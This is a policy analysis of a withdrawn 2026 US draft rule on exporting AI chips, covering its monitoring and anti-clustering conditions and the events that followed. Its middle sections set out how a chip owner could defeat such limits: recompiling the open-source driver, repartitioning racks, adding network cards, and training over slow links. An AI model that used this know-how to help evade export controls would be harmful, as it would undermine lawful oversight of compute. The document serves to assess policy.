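Nvidia rates the GPU in its GB300 systems at 15 petaFLOPS, or 15,000 trillion operations per second, for dense 4-bit calculations. Its specification for Nvidia's 72-GPU DGX GB300 system gives a total of 1,080 petaFLOPS, which also comes to 15 for each GPU. The TPP is therefore:

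15,000 × 4 = 60,000 per GPU

60,000 × 1,000 = 60,000,000 for 1,000 GPUs

Bit length matters more for the GB300 than for the H100 because the GB300 is unusually fast at 4-bit work. Its dense 8-bit rate is 5 petaFLOPS, which would give a TPP of only 40,000, but the EAR use a chip's highest TPP at any bit length.

The limit was probably 60 million TPP, because both TrendForce and Fudan refer to GB300 GPUs. Strictly, though, GB300 can refer to Nvidia's "superchip", which combines one ordinary processor with two of these GPUs. If the draft counted superchips, the limit would have been 120 million TPP.

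That is the TPP of about 3,800 H100s, and more than twice the 26.9 million that the January 2025 exception allowed each recipient per year, according to Export Compliance Daily. The draft would have exempted more computing power than the earlier exception, but with stricter limits on what the buyer could do with it.

The 4-bit figure somewhat overstates the advantage for training, since developers do much of that work at 8 or 16 bits. At 8 bits, 1,000 GB300s match about 2,500 H100s. That is still more computing power than the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. If the buyer could link the chips, a purchase in the draft's smallest tier could have been enough to train a model that was among the world's best at the end of 2024. This may have been a reason for the anti-clustering condition, besides the risk that buyers would pool small orders.

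### What remains unknown

The permitted cluster size is the most important missing detail. Nvidia sells the GPU used in the GB300 in servers of eight and in racks of 72. A buyer in the lowest tier could have owned up to 1,000 of these GPUs. The permitted size would have affected a training run of 10²⁶ operations at peak 8-bit speed as follows.

| Largest cluster allowed | Time for the run |
|---|---|
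| One server of 8 GPUs | About 79 years |
| One rack of 72 GPUs | Nearly 9 years |
| All 1,000 GPUs | Under 8 months |

Real runs would take two or three times as long. The words "linked to other chips" could also mean only that the 1,000 chips could not be linked to chips from *other* purchases, in which case the condition would have allowed the whole order to work as one cluster.

The monitoring could have been anything from a yearly inventory to a location check every few minutes. Reuters did not report how long it would last, whether the exporter had to pass the results to BIS, or what would happen if a chip stopped responding. An exporter would have needed these details to estimate the cost. Monitoring a chip for a year after delivery is a much smaller commitment than monitoring it until it is scrapped, especially if the original buyer resells it.

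It is also uncertain which company would have done the monitoring. Alper and Nellis named Nvidia and AMD as examples of exporters, but small buyers often get their chips inside servers from another company, and under the EAR the exporter is generally whoever sends the goods abroad. For many orders that would have been a server company such as International Computer Concepts, whose customers might be using Nvidia's monitoring tools and sending the data to Nvidia. Nvidia would have had to share that data or monitor other companies' sales itself, or each server company would have needed its own system. Larger sellers could have spread the cost of a system over many orders, but a small one might have found it easier to apply for licences.

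Reuters did not report who would write the anti-clustering software. Nvidia might have supplied it with its drivers, an independent company might have sold it, or the recipient might have adapted its existing management software. In each case, it is unclear who would have tested the software. If BIS had to approve each product, buyers might have waited months for the first one. If the recipient could choose any program advertised as limiting the linking of chips, the exporter would have had little evidence that it worked.

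There was also no report of a penalty specific to the conditions, or of who would be responsible if a customer later removed the software. Without that information, a cautious seller might have requested a licence for every order, which would have defeated the purpose of the exemption.

### Commerce's defence and the Gulf deals

Commerce responded on X on 5 March, confirming that it was debating new rules but denying that they would resemble the Biden administration's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. The department said it wanted to promote "secure exports of the American tech stack", meaning chips and the software, models and services that run on them. It said officials were discussing how to formalise the approach from its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

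According to Fudan, Commerce had authorised exports to two companies in those countries in 2025, equivalent to as many as 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Emirates had accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and had promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years. Reuters reported that the administration had already required government-to-government assurances from Saudi Arabia.

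These agreements explain the upper tiers fairly well, since officials had negotiated security terms and investment with two rich governments and now proposed to ask the same of others. They explain very little about the lowest tier, because a hospital that wants fifty chips has no investment to offer and no national government bargaining for it. Commerce's statement did not mention the exemption or either of its conditions.

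Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration who had moved to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help stop diversion to China and make the construction of the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But Khan called the licence requirements "overly broad" because they applied everywhere, and feared that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies.

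Commerce's own account gave some support to that fear, since its model was two deals in which the buyers' countries promised investment. Alper and Nellis also judged that the proposal would give the administration ample leverage to negotiate investment. The fear applies much less to the small-order exemption, for which Reuters reported technical conditions but no investment requirement. If those conditions had worked, they would have served the security purpose that Khan supported.

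Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raised a related objection in April. Allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their industries around American chip policy, which the paper called "inconsistent and mercurial". A government that expects the rules to change again within a year has less reason to make a lasting concession in exchange for chips. This weakens the case for using exports as leverage, even if the aim is legitimate.

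### Opposition in the White House and industry

The clearest opposition came from inside the administration. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls or the administration's policy of encouraging AI exports. Another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". That description is hard to reconcile with a 129-page draft, in its sixth version, that Commerce had cleared and BIS had submitted as a final rule. The official may have meant that the White House had not yet agreed to any of it.

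Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool and would probably want some say in how much access other countries received. The dispute may therefore have been over how to control exports rather than whether to. A worldwide licensing system would have had BIS control exports under published rules, while separate deals would have left more of that control with the president.

An industry source told Axios that the draft was "diffusion 2.0". The comparison is fair in that both rules would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but they treated countries differently. As Freifeld explained, the Biden rule let close allies receive unlimited chips, capped the number for much of the rest of the world and blocked countries of concern. The March draft reportedly put buyers in allied countries through the same tiers as everyone else. It did not cover model weights, which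 the Biden rule had restricted.

Tom's Hardware called the new draft considerably stricter than the Biden rule. That was probably true for a German company, which would have lost its favoured position, but it is less clear for an Indian company, since Reuters described no fixed national limit like the one India had faced under the earlier rule. Much would have depended on how quickly BIS processed applications and how many it refused. Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* (2026) made this point on the day of the leak, suggesting that chipmakers would probably welcome a system that approved sales quickly and oppose one that delayed them.

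Nvidia and AMD did not immediately comment. Their share prices on the day of the Bloomberg report are sometimes cited as evidence of alarm, but they are weak evidence of what investors thought of the rule, let alone of its conditions for small buyers. Fudan noted falls of 1.7 per cent for Nvidia and 2 per cent for AMD that afternoon, but Nvidia closed up 0.2 per cent and AMD closed down 1.3 per cent. Movements that small are common on an ordinary day.

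### The sovereignty objection

Critics outside the United States worried about who would control computing equipment in their countries. The trade publication Capacity wrote that the draft created uncertainty about construction schedules, fair competition and, above all, "digital sovereignty", a country's ability to run its own digital infrastructure without depending on a foreign government.

Fudan developed the argument furthest. It expected BIS to routinely send American officials into foreign data centres to inspect servers and read operating logs. Companies seeking large numbers of chips might also have had to disclose their customers, their business plans and even the design of their AI models. They might then have had to choose between getting chips and keeping their customers' trust. Fudan warned that such data centres would become something like a US "enclave" abroad.

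Some of this goes beyond what news organisations had reported. Reuters mentioned possible visits only for installations of up to 200,000 chips, and did not report that officials would read logs or that buyers would have to reveal model designs. BIS already inspected exported goods abroad, normally with the host government's cooperation, but making inspections a condition for major data centres in friendly countries would have been a considerable change. European governments that were spending public money to reduce their dependence on American technology had reason to object.

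Fudan also applied the argument to small orders, so its reaction came closest to addressing the monitoring condition. It warned that American regulators could gain access to the location and operating status of servers even at a research institution in Europe or Asia. On this view, the exemption for small buyers would have extended US supervision to thousands of organisations that export officials had previously ignored.

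As with location checks, the strength of this objection depends on how much data the exporter would have collected, and the US government might have been able to demand that data. Monitoring by the exporter would have kept US officials out of the building, but a foreign government might not have found it much more acceptable than monitoring by those officials.

Fudan's discussion did not cover the anti-clustering software, which arguably raises the same problem more sharply, because it restricts what owners can do with their machines, while monitoring lets a foreign party learn about them. The other critics concentrated on the worldwide licence requirement, the investment terms and the possible use of both as leverage. Their silence on the conditions does not show that they approved. Bloomberg's report had first drawn attention to the licensing system, and the Reuters report covered the conditions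 in one sentence, with too little detail for a company or government to judge the burden.

### The withdrawal

Commerce withdrew the draft on Friday 13 March, fifteen days after OIRA received it and one day after the review deadline Axios had reported. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) recorded OIRA's notice the next day. The notice said only that the review had ended and that the department had withdrawn the rule, according to *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026).

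When Freifeld asked about the withdrawal, a US official replied that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft", and that all the discussions in the press had been preliminary. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that the proposal had never got beyond an early stage. The official did not quite say that, and the proposal's submission as a final rule contradicts it. The words "remains a draft" also left open the possibility that Commerce would revise the text and resubmit it.

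A former official told Freifeld that the decision probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to achieve global dominance in AI while protecting national security. This was an outsider's judgement, but it fits what the White House told Axios eight days earlier. Fudan, summarising press reports, also wrote that several departments had proposed changes. In an earlier version of the story, Freifeld (2026) reported that people familiar with the draft found it "quite burdensome", although Commerce had promised something simpler than the Biden rule.

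None of these people publicly blamed the monitoring or anti-clustering condition. Both conditions would have added to the burden, so they may have been among the provisions officials disliked. But the complaint could equally have been about preclearance, government assurances or the number of licences BIS would have had to process, and the White House official's objection was broad enough to cover the whole text. There is no known evidence that either condition caused the withdrawal.

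For the time being, exporters did not have to monitor small orders in friendly countries or ask customers to limit the linking of chips. The rule the draft would have replaced was still in the regulations but unenforced when GAO issued its decision on 12 May.

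## What anti-clustering software could and could not have done

No public account of the March 2026 draft describes the anti-clustering software. Alper and Nellis reported only what it had to prevent, so the best guide to what it could have done is the technology that existed in 2026.

A limit on linking chips could have gone in the driver, the chip's firmware, the software that manages links within a rack, or the network cards and switches that connect racks. The recipient controls the settings in most of these places, which is a serious weakness in a limit meant to constrain the recipient.

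### The driver

The driver, the program a server's operating system uses to control a chip, would have been the easiest place to put a limit, because AI programs reach the chip through it and Nvidia could have shipped the change in an ordinary update. The driver could have counted the chips in a job and kept the job from starting if it used more than a set number. Nvidia could also have put the limit in NCCL, its library for exchanging data among GPUs.

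A server's administrator can delete or replace any of these programs or edit their settings, so ordinary software can't enforce a limit on an administrator who chooses not to run it. The limit holds only if something the administrator can't change, such as the chip itself, does not work without the right software.

Nvidia's driver is especially easy to alter because the part that runs in the core of the operating system is open source. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) announced that the newest platforms, including Blackwell, would require this open version. Its licences let anyone modify the code. A buyer of GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, could therefore have found any limit that Nvidia put in this code and compiled a driver without it.

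The exporter could not have relied on attestation to catch this, because a GPU's signed report doesn't cover the whole driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a programmer described loading a modified driver on a server and finding that the GPU still passed verification. A reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of its permanent settings and its firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

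The programmer concluded that the server's main processor would have to verify the driver as part of its own attestation. This is feasible because many servers have a security chip that can produce a signed record of the operating system and drivers loaded at start-up. An exporter could have required every recipient to run an approved combination. A hospital's IT staff would then have needed a newly approved version after each security update and could not have installed their own drivers. A signed report also covers only the moment the server produced it, so the exporter would have had to request reports often and follow up on unexplained restarts.

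### The chip's firmware

Firmware is a better place for a limit on clustering, because Nvidia signs it and the chip rejects altered versions. An exporter could have used attestation to check remotely which firmware version each GB300 was running.

However, genuine firmware would not necessarily have been the restricted version. Nvidia would presumably have kept signing an unrestricted version for customers with export licences, and a chip that accepts any firmware with Nvidia's signature would accept it. Attestation could have revealed a switch to the unrestricted version afterwards. To prevent the switch, Nvidia would have had to make the chips for small orders accept only the restricted version, for example by setting permanent fuses at the factory. The exporter would then have been selling a different product, quite close to a fixed set, instead of asking the recipient to use some software.

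The firmware would also have had to identify which data to hold back. Data for a GPU in another rack leaves through the same network card as answers to users, saved copies of the model and everything else the server sends. A cap on all outgoing data, like the 1 gigabyte per second in BIS's 2023 example, avoids this problem, but newer training methods can work within such a cap.

Nvidia's earlier limit on cryptocurrency mining, which relied on both driver and firmware, is not an encouraging precedent. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported that some miners had called it pointless. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the reason for the limit, and users soon found that a new Nvidia driver had restored full mining speed. A company with 1,000 GB300s, worth tens of millions of dollars, would have had far more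 money and engineering skill than most miners. But it would also have risked losing access to American chips if it got round the software, a risk miners did not face.

### Link management inside a rack

The closest thing to anti-clustering software that Nvidia already offered was a feature for dividing up a rack. Nvidia's *NVLink Partition Management* explains how an administrator can split the rack's 72 GPUs into "partitions" that cannot exchange data over NVLink, such as two partitions of 36. Management software on the rack's switches sets routes and memory addresses so that a GPU can reach only the others in its own partition, according to a user guide from NVIDIA (2025). A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time.

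Nvidia designed its partitioning feature for operators who rent one rack to several customers. Its guide distinguishes the administrator, who allocates partitions, from the tenants, who run jobs inside them. The feature works well for restraining tenants. Under the March 2026 draft, however, the recipient would often have been the administrator, who can put all 72 GPUs back into one partition with a few documented commands. The exporter might have noticed a gap in its monitoring data, because changing partitions disrupts running jobs and requires the servers to reset the affected GPUs or restart.

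The exporter could instead have kept administrator access for itself, much as the safeguard plans of the 1990s reserved maintenance for the exporter's staff. This would have made the limit on clustering far stronger, but it would also have given an American company a permanent login to the computers of every small foreign customer.

Attestation would not have shown whether the partitions were in place. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the information that switches in a GB200 rack, the GB300's predecessor, can sign. The list includes the switch firmware, the start-up software and some start-up settings, but not the partitions. A switch could therefore have passed every check even with all 72 GPUs linked. Each server also reports which partition its GPUs belong to, but the report reaches the exporter through software the recipient controls.

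Even an unbreakable partition would have isolated GPUs only on NVLink. Nvidia warns in its documentation that partitioning does not isolate GPUs on other networks, which a buyer would have used to connect thirteen racks to each other.

### Network cards and switches

Racks usually communicate over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a fast networking standard common in supercomputers. An InfiniBand network has a central program that could enforce a limit. NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager* describes a version, built into the switch, that finds every device on the network, sets the routes between them and divides them into partitions. This version can manage up to 2,048 machines, many more than a buyer of 1,000 chips would own. As with NVLink, the owner's staff configure it.

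Attestation can prove which firmware Nvidia's recent network cards are running. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards among the products that support it. If Nvidia had written card firmware that blocked connections between racks, an exporter could have confirmed that a particular card was running it.

The exporter could not have confirmed in this way that the rack contained no other cards. Lenovo Press notes that customers can add fast networking to Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack through spare slots, one of which can carry 128 gigabytes per second. A recipient could have put another company's card there and connected it to another company's switch. GAO's experts had raised the same problem in 2000. To rule out extra cards, the exporter would have needed a trustworthy inventory of everything in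 the rack, or an inspector.

A limit in any of these places would still have stopped an engineer from unknowingly breaking the terms of the exemption by connecting two racks. A buyer who had removed the software would also have found it hard to claim later that the link was an accident, which matters because the law punishes wilful violations more heavily.

### What a working limit would have changed

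Assume that a GB300 GPU performs 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak, the rate used earlier, and that training achieves 40 per cent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so 1,000 GPUs would perform

1,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

One rack of 72 GPUs would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The group's memory also limits the size of the model. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes, and training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, plus memory for intermediate results, which the last column leaves out.

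| Largest group with fast links | Operations in 90 days | Largest model that fits during training |
|---|---|---|
| One server of 8 GPUs | 1.2 × 10²³ | 144 billion parameters |
| One rack of 72 GPUs | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 trillion parameters |
| All 1,000 GPUs | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 18 trillion parameters |

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A buyer with 1,000 linked GB300s could have done the same training in 19 days, whereas a single rack would have needed about nine months.

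The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains. The 1,000 linked chips would have reached that figure in 58 days, and one rack in a little over two years. A one-rack limit would therefore have made training such models impractical for most small buyers, provided that racks without fast links could not work together.

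A rack-level limit would have done little to restrict model size. It takes about 200 H100s to hold a trillion-parameter model during training, but a single GB300 rack can just about hold one. As each generation of racks gains memory, a limit of one rack allows larger models.

Anti-clustering software would have made the most difference for pooled orders. Twenty buyers with 1,000 GB300s each could together have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, three times the threshold above which the Biden administration had once required developers to report their training runs (10²⁶ operations). If the software had confined each rack to its own work, the same 20,000 chips could have trained hundreds of smaller models but no large one.

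### Training a model over slow links

Whether racks without fast links can train one model together depends largely on how often they have to exchange data. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which replaces the usual exchange after every step with much rarer ones. Each group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps. Each group's new parameters are then compared with the old ones, and the differences averaged:

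average change = (1/M) × Σ (old parameters − new parameters of group m)

Here M is the number of groups. The method uses this average to update the shared model, and every group starts again from the new version. If the groups exchange data every 500 steps, average traffic falls about 500-fold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the method's inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small reduction in performance.

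This changes the earlier example of sixteen groups of H100s training a 70-billion-parameter model over links of 1 gigabyte per second. An exchange still takes 280 seconds, but the groups now work for 2,000 seconds between exchanges. A run of 50,000 steps includes 100 exchanges and takes about 2.6 days instead of more than five months. (The comparison assumes that the model learns as much from each step, which is a little generous to DiLoCo.)

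Each exchange is as large as before, so the network is idle most of the time and then very busy. Later versions spread out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments and sending them in turn while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step. The groups exchange fragments with a central program instead of with each other, and no group has to wait for a slow or broken one.

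Google's researchers compared eight such groups with conventional training. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tests with the new method and 70.1 with the conventional one. On image tests the scores were 58.8 and 58.7. The new method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Results were also similar for models of 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

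The researchers then mixed two generations of Google's AI chips, so that the slowest groups ran 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and added further variation in speed. The groups kept working without pauses, and the trained model performed about as well as one from a run in which every group waited for the slowest. This matters for small orders because chips that a buyer collects over several years, or that several buyers pool, will rarely all be the same type.

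In a separate test, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is at most 0.63 gigabytes per second, which is below the cap in BIS's 2023 example, so a chip with that cap could have taken part in the run.

Even slower links make training much less efficient but don't stop it. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested connections of 100 and 200 megabits per second, at least 40 times slower than BIS's cap. Conventional training kept the chips busy about 1 per cent of the time. DiLoCo, with an exchange every 100 steps, kept them busy 36 per cent of the time at 100 megabits per second and 53 per cent at 200. The DiLoCo model was somewhat worse at predicting text. After 10 billion tokens, its perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) was 18.65, compared with 17.53 for conventional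 training.

All these models are small. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² operations, which one GB300 rack could perform in two and a half days, so someone training a model of that size would not need to connect racks. The results show that the method works, but they don't establish that quality holds up in runs hundreds of times larger, where an anti-clustering limit would matter.

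Epoch AI estimated how large a training run over the internet could be, starting from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained this way with about 6 × 10²² operations. The machines worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data. Epoch AI calculated that sending fewer and less precise numbers could allow about 64 times as much computation over the same links, and that exchanging data in the background could allow another factor of four. Together these would permit a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly as many as 1,000 GB300s could perform in 90 days. But it noted that developers had not yet tested many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

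### The cost of avoiding fast links

The best reply to this evidence is that slow links are still a disadvantage, and that developers who can afford fast ones buy them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* points out that in ordinary training the chips update each other several times per second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but predicts that developers will build much larger single sites first. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project than its earlier ones, on a centralised system.

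Splitting a training run across separate racks wastes some computation. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If that pattern continued, the divisor for thirteen separate GB300 racks would be about 1.65. Their 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days would achieve only as much as about 9 × 10²⁴ in a single cluster. A buyer blocked from using fast links between racks would therefore lose around 40 per cent of the chips' value for training. If the racks could not be used together at all, the largest run would be 92 per cent smaller than in a single cluster.

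Google's newer results suggest a smaller loss, since eight groups matched conventional training on the tests. But test scores can hide small differences in how well a model has learned, so the two findings may not conflict. A loss of 40 per cent would probably matter a great deal to a company competing at the frontier, but much less to a buyer who can't legally get a bigger cluster.

The limit would be stricter at the server level. In the simplest form of DiLoCo, every group holds the whole model, so a group of eight GB300s could train a model of at most about 144 billion parameters. Developers can instead divide the model among groups. Epoch AI describes an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Pluralis trained this way by compressing the data passing between groups. Nobody had yet shown that the technique worked for a model too big for a GB300 server.

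Coordination is the other difficulty, and how hard it is depends on who is cooperating. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect their own distant data centres from communities that train models over the internet. Epoch AI doubts that the communities will collect enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. At the end of 2025, the communities' largest completed training runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, and the biggest active network Epoch AI found was performing 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

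This offers little reassurance about a single buyer in the draft's smallest tier. A thousand GB300s at 40 per cent of their peak would achieve 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than twice that network's rate. They could also be in one room, under one owner, with no unreliable volunteers to manage, so the buyer's only disadvantage would be lower efficiency.

The reply is much stronger for pooled orders. Twenty buyers in different countries would have to share a model, trust each other not to steal or damage it, and keep the arrangement out of twenty sets of exporters' records. Any one of the buyers could reveal it. An anti-clustering limit would have added some technical difficulty to a scheme that was already hard to organise.

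Training with rare data exchanges would also have made the monitoring condition less useful, because it removes most of the traffic that could reveal a cluster. The remaining traffic can look like the copying of a large model from one place to another, which AI companies do for ordinary reasons. Software that blocked every such transfer would have made the chips hard to use at all.

Exporters could have looked at other signs, such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs trained to recognise AI training from such data have been right 95 per cent of the time when operators cooperated. Their accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training across several providers, and researchers have not systematically tested them on operators who deliberately disguise their training. They would also detect only that training was happening, so the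 exporter would still have to find out whether thirteen busy racks were training the same model or separate ones.

### Running models and reinforcement learning

A buyer who only wants to run a finished model needs far fewer links. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server of eight GB300s has 2,304 gigabytes of memory. Even the strictest plausible limit would have let a buyer run a separate copy of a model that size on each server it owned.

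Larger groups of chips can still make running a model cheaper. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes using 320 H800s together to generate the model's answers efficiently. A limit of eight chips would therefore have raised the cost of serving many users, including for harmless businesses. It would not have kept anyone from using a capable model, because a misuser could download one that somebody else had trained.

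Reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to improve models' reasoning, falls between training and running a model. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI explains that generating the attempts takes more chip time than the training step. Machines can generate the attempts with a version of the model a few training steps old, which gives new versions time to arrive over a slow link.

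Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines helped improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computation as those that did the training. At two bytes per parameter, each new version of a model this size is 64 gigabytes, which takes about a minute to send over a 1-gigabyte-per-second link. The attempts sent back are text and take up very little space.

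A buyer with thirteen unlinked racks could therefore have trained on two or three of them and used the rest to generate attempts. The buyer would also have needed a starting model, but could have downloaded one. Dividing the work this way weakens the anti-clustering condition more than DiLoCo does, because it requires no unusual training method and most of the chips would be doing the kind of work the condition was meant to allow.

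### Comparison with hardware-enabled mechanisms

A fixed set would have been harder to remove than ordinary software, but training over slow links weakens it in the same way. O'Gara and colleagues expected such methods to do the most damage to limits on cluster size and to reports on what chips are computing, and less to licensing and location checks. A chip without a valid licence can't contribute to a training run however rarely it exchanges data, and a location check can detect a chip in the wrong country whether or not it is linked to others.

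Some of the mechanisms that are harder to defeat were no closer to being ready. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated software location checks as achievable in the near term, but described licensing enforced by the chip as still needing research and development. It called on-chip limits on linking chips together "speculative", but rated limits on cluster size through outside infrastructure as near-term. Commerce could therefore have asked for software in March 2026 and received some, but it probably would not have stopped a determined owner.

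| Measure | Who enforces it | Where it runs | Resistance to tampering | What it detects or prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring condition | The exporter | Not reported; possibly the recipient's servers and the exporter's systems | Low for data the recipient can edit, higher for signed reports | Could detect missing chips or altered firmware, but does not block anything |
| Anti-clustering condition | The recipient, perhaps with checks by the exporter | Software of an unknown kind | Low if the recipient administers the machine | Could prevent fast links in ordinary use, but not training with rare exchanges |
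| Fixed set | The chip, using a group chosen by the manufacturer | The chip's hardware and firmware | Potentially high, but one compromised chip per group could connect the groups | Prevents fast links outside the group, but not long runs inside it |
| Offline licensing | Whoever issues the licences | The chip's firmware or hardware | Moderate in firmware, potentially high in hardware; an owner must defeat it on every chip | Stops chips without a valid licence, but limits linking only if the licence measures it |
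| Location verification | Whoever runs the servers and follows up failed checks | The chip and servers in known places | High against a false claim to be nearby, low against a refusal to answer | Can show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, but not who uses it or what it is linked to |

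## March to December 2026: what Commerce and Congress did next

On 16 March 2026, three days after withdrawing the draft, Commerce turned to promoting AI exports. President Trump had ordered the department in July 2025 to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign customers packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, with diplomatic and financial help from the government. The order required those companies to comply with export controls, so the programme did not relax any licence requirement. The programme was also of little use to a university that wanted fifty chips, and it did not settle what would replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

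### Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the EAR and made it part of a new worldwide requirement. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, but it left the rule in the regulations, so exporters could wonder whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Chinese AI companies might have used operations in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.

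BIS responded on Sunday 31 May 2026 with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. The guidance argued that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. The argument is reasonable, but BIS took a year to make it publicly.

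The guidance was more lenient about chips that buyers already had. "Until further notice", "bona fide" data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing them. General Prohibition 10 forbids these activities when someone knows of a violation, so BIS was probably reassuring operators whose chips had arrived without a required licence.

Location verification would not have exposed this kind of sale. The chips could have been in Malaysia, as listed in the paperwork, and the only problem would have been who owned the buyer.

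### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, the Nvidia customer that drew the most scrutiny in 2026, was far too big to qualify for the draft's small-order exemption. The Singapore company rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Even at $100,000 per chip, that would buy 120,000 chips. Investigators are trying to determine whether some of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

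In an unusual step, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November, seventeen months after the visit.

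Singapore and Malaysia are also investigating. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that passed through on their way to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Malaysia is checking whether companies re-exported chips. Regular location checks could have helped with both inquiries but would not have revealed anything about Megaspeed's rental business, which US rules did not forbid at the time.

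The affair became a political crisis in November. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Democrats began examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce had influenced the investigation, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

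The two departments defended their record in their joint statement, saying that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". In December 2025 the public total for prosecuted cases had been $160 million. Even $2 billion would be about 80,000 chips at $25,000 each, so the gap between the prosecuted cases and outside estimates of smuggling is much smaller than it looked a year earlier.

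### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its new rule on the same day as the Megaspeed statement, and it took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Agencies rarely say this about their own regulations. The council is part of the White House, whose officials had complained in March that Commerce's draft did not reflect the president's policy.

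The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence". BIS explains in a footnote that it took the term from an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The change has no technical meaning. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip such as an H100, and "SI" does not refer to AI that surpasses human abilities.

The main provision concerns rented computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", including in Germany or Japan, although Johnson wrote that the restricted data centres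 were in the embargoed countries.

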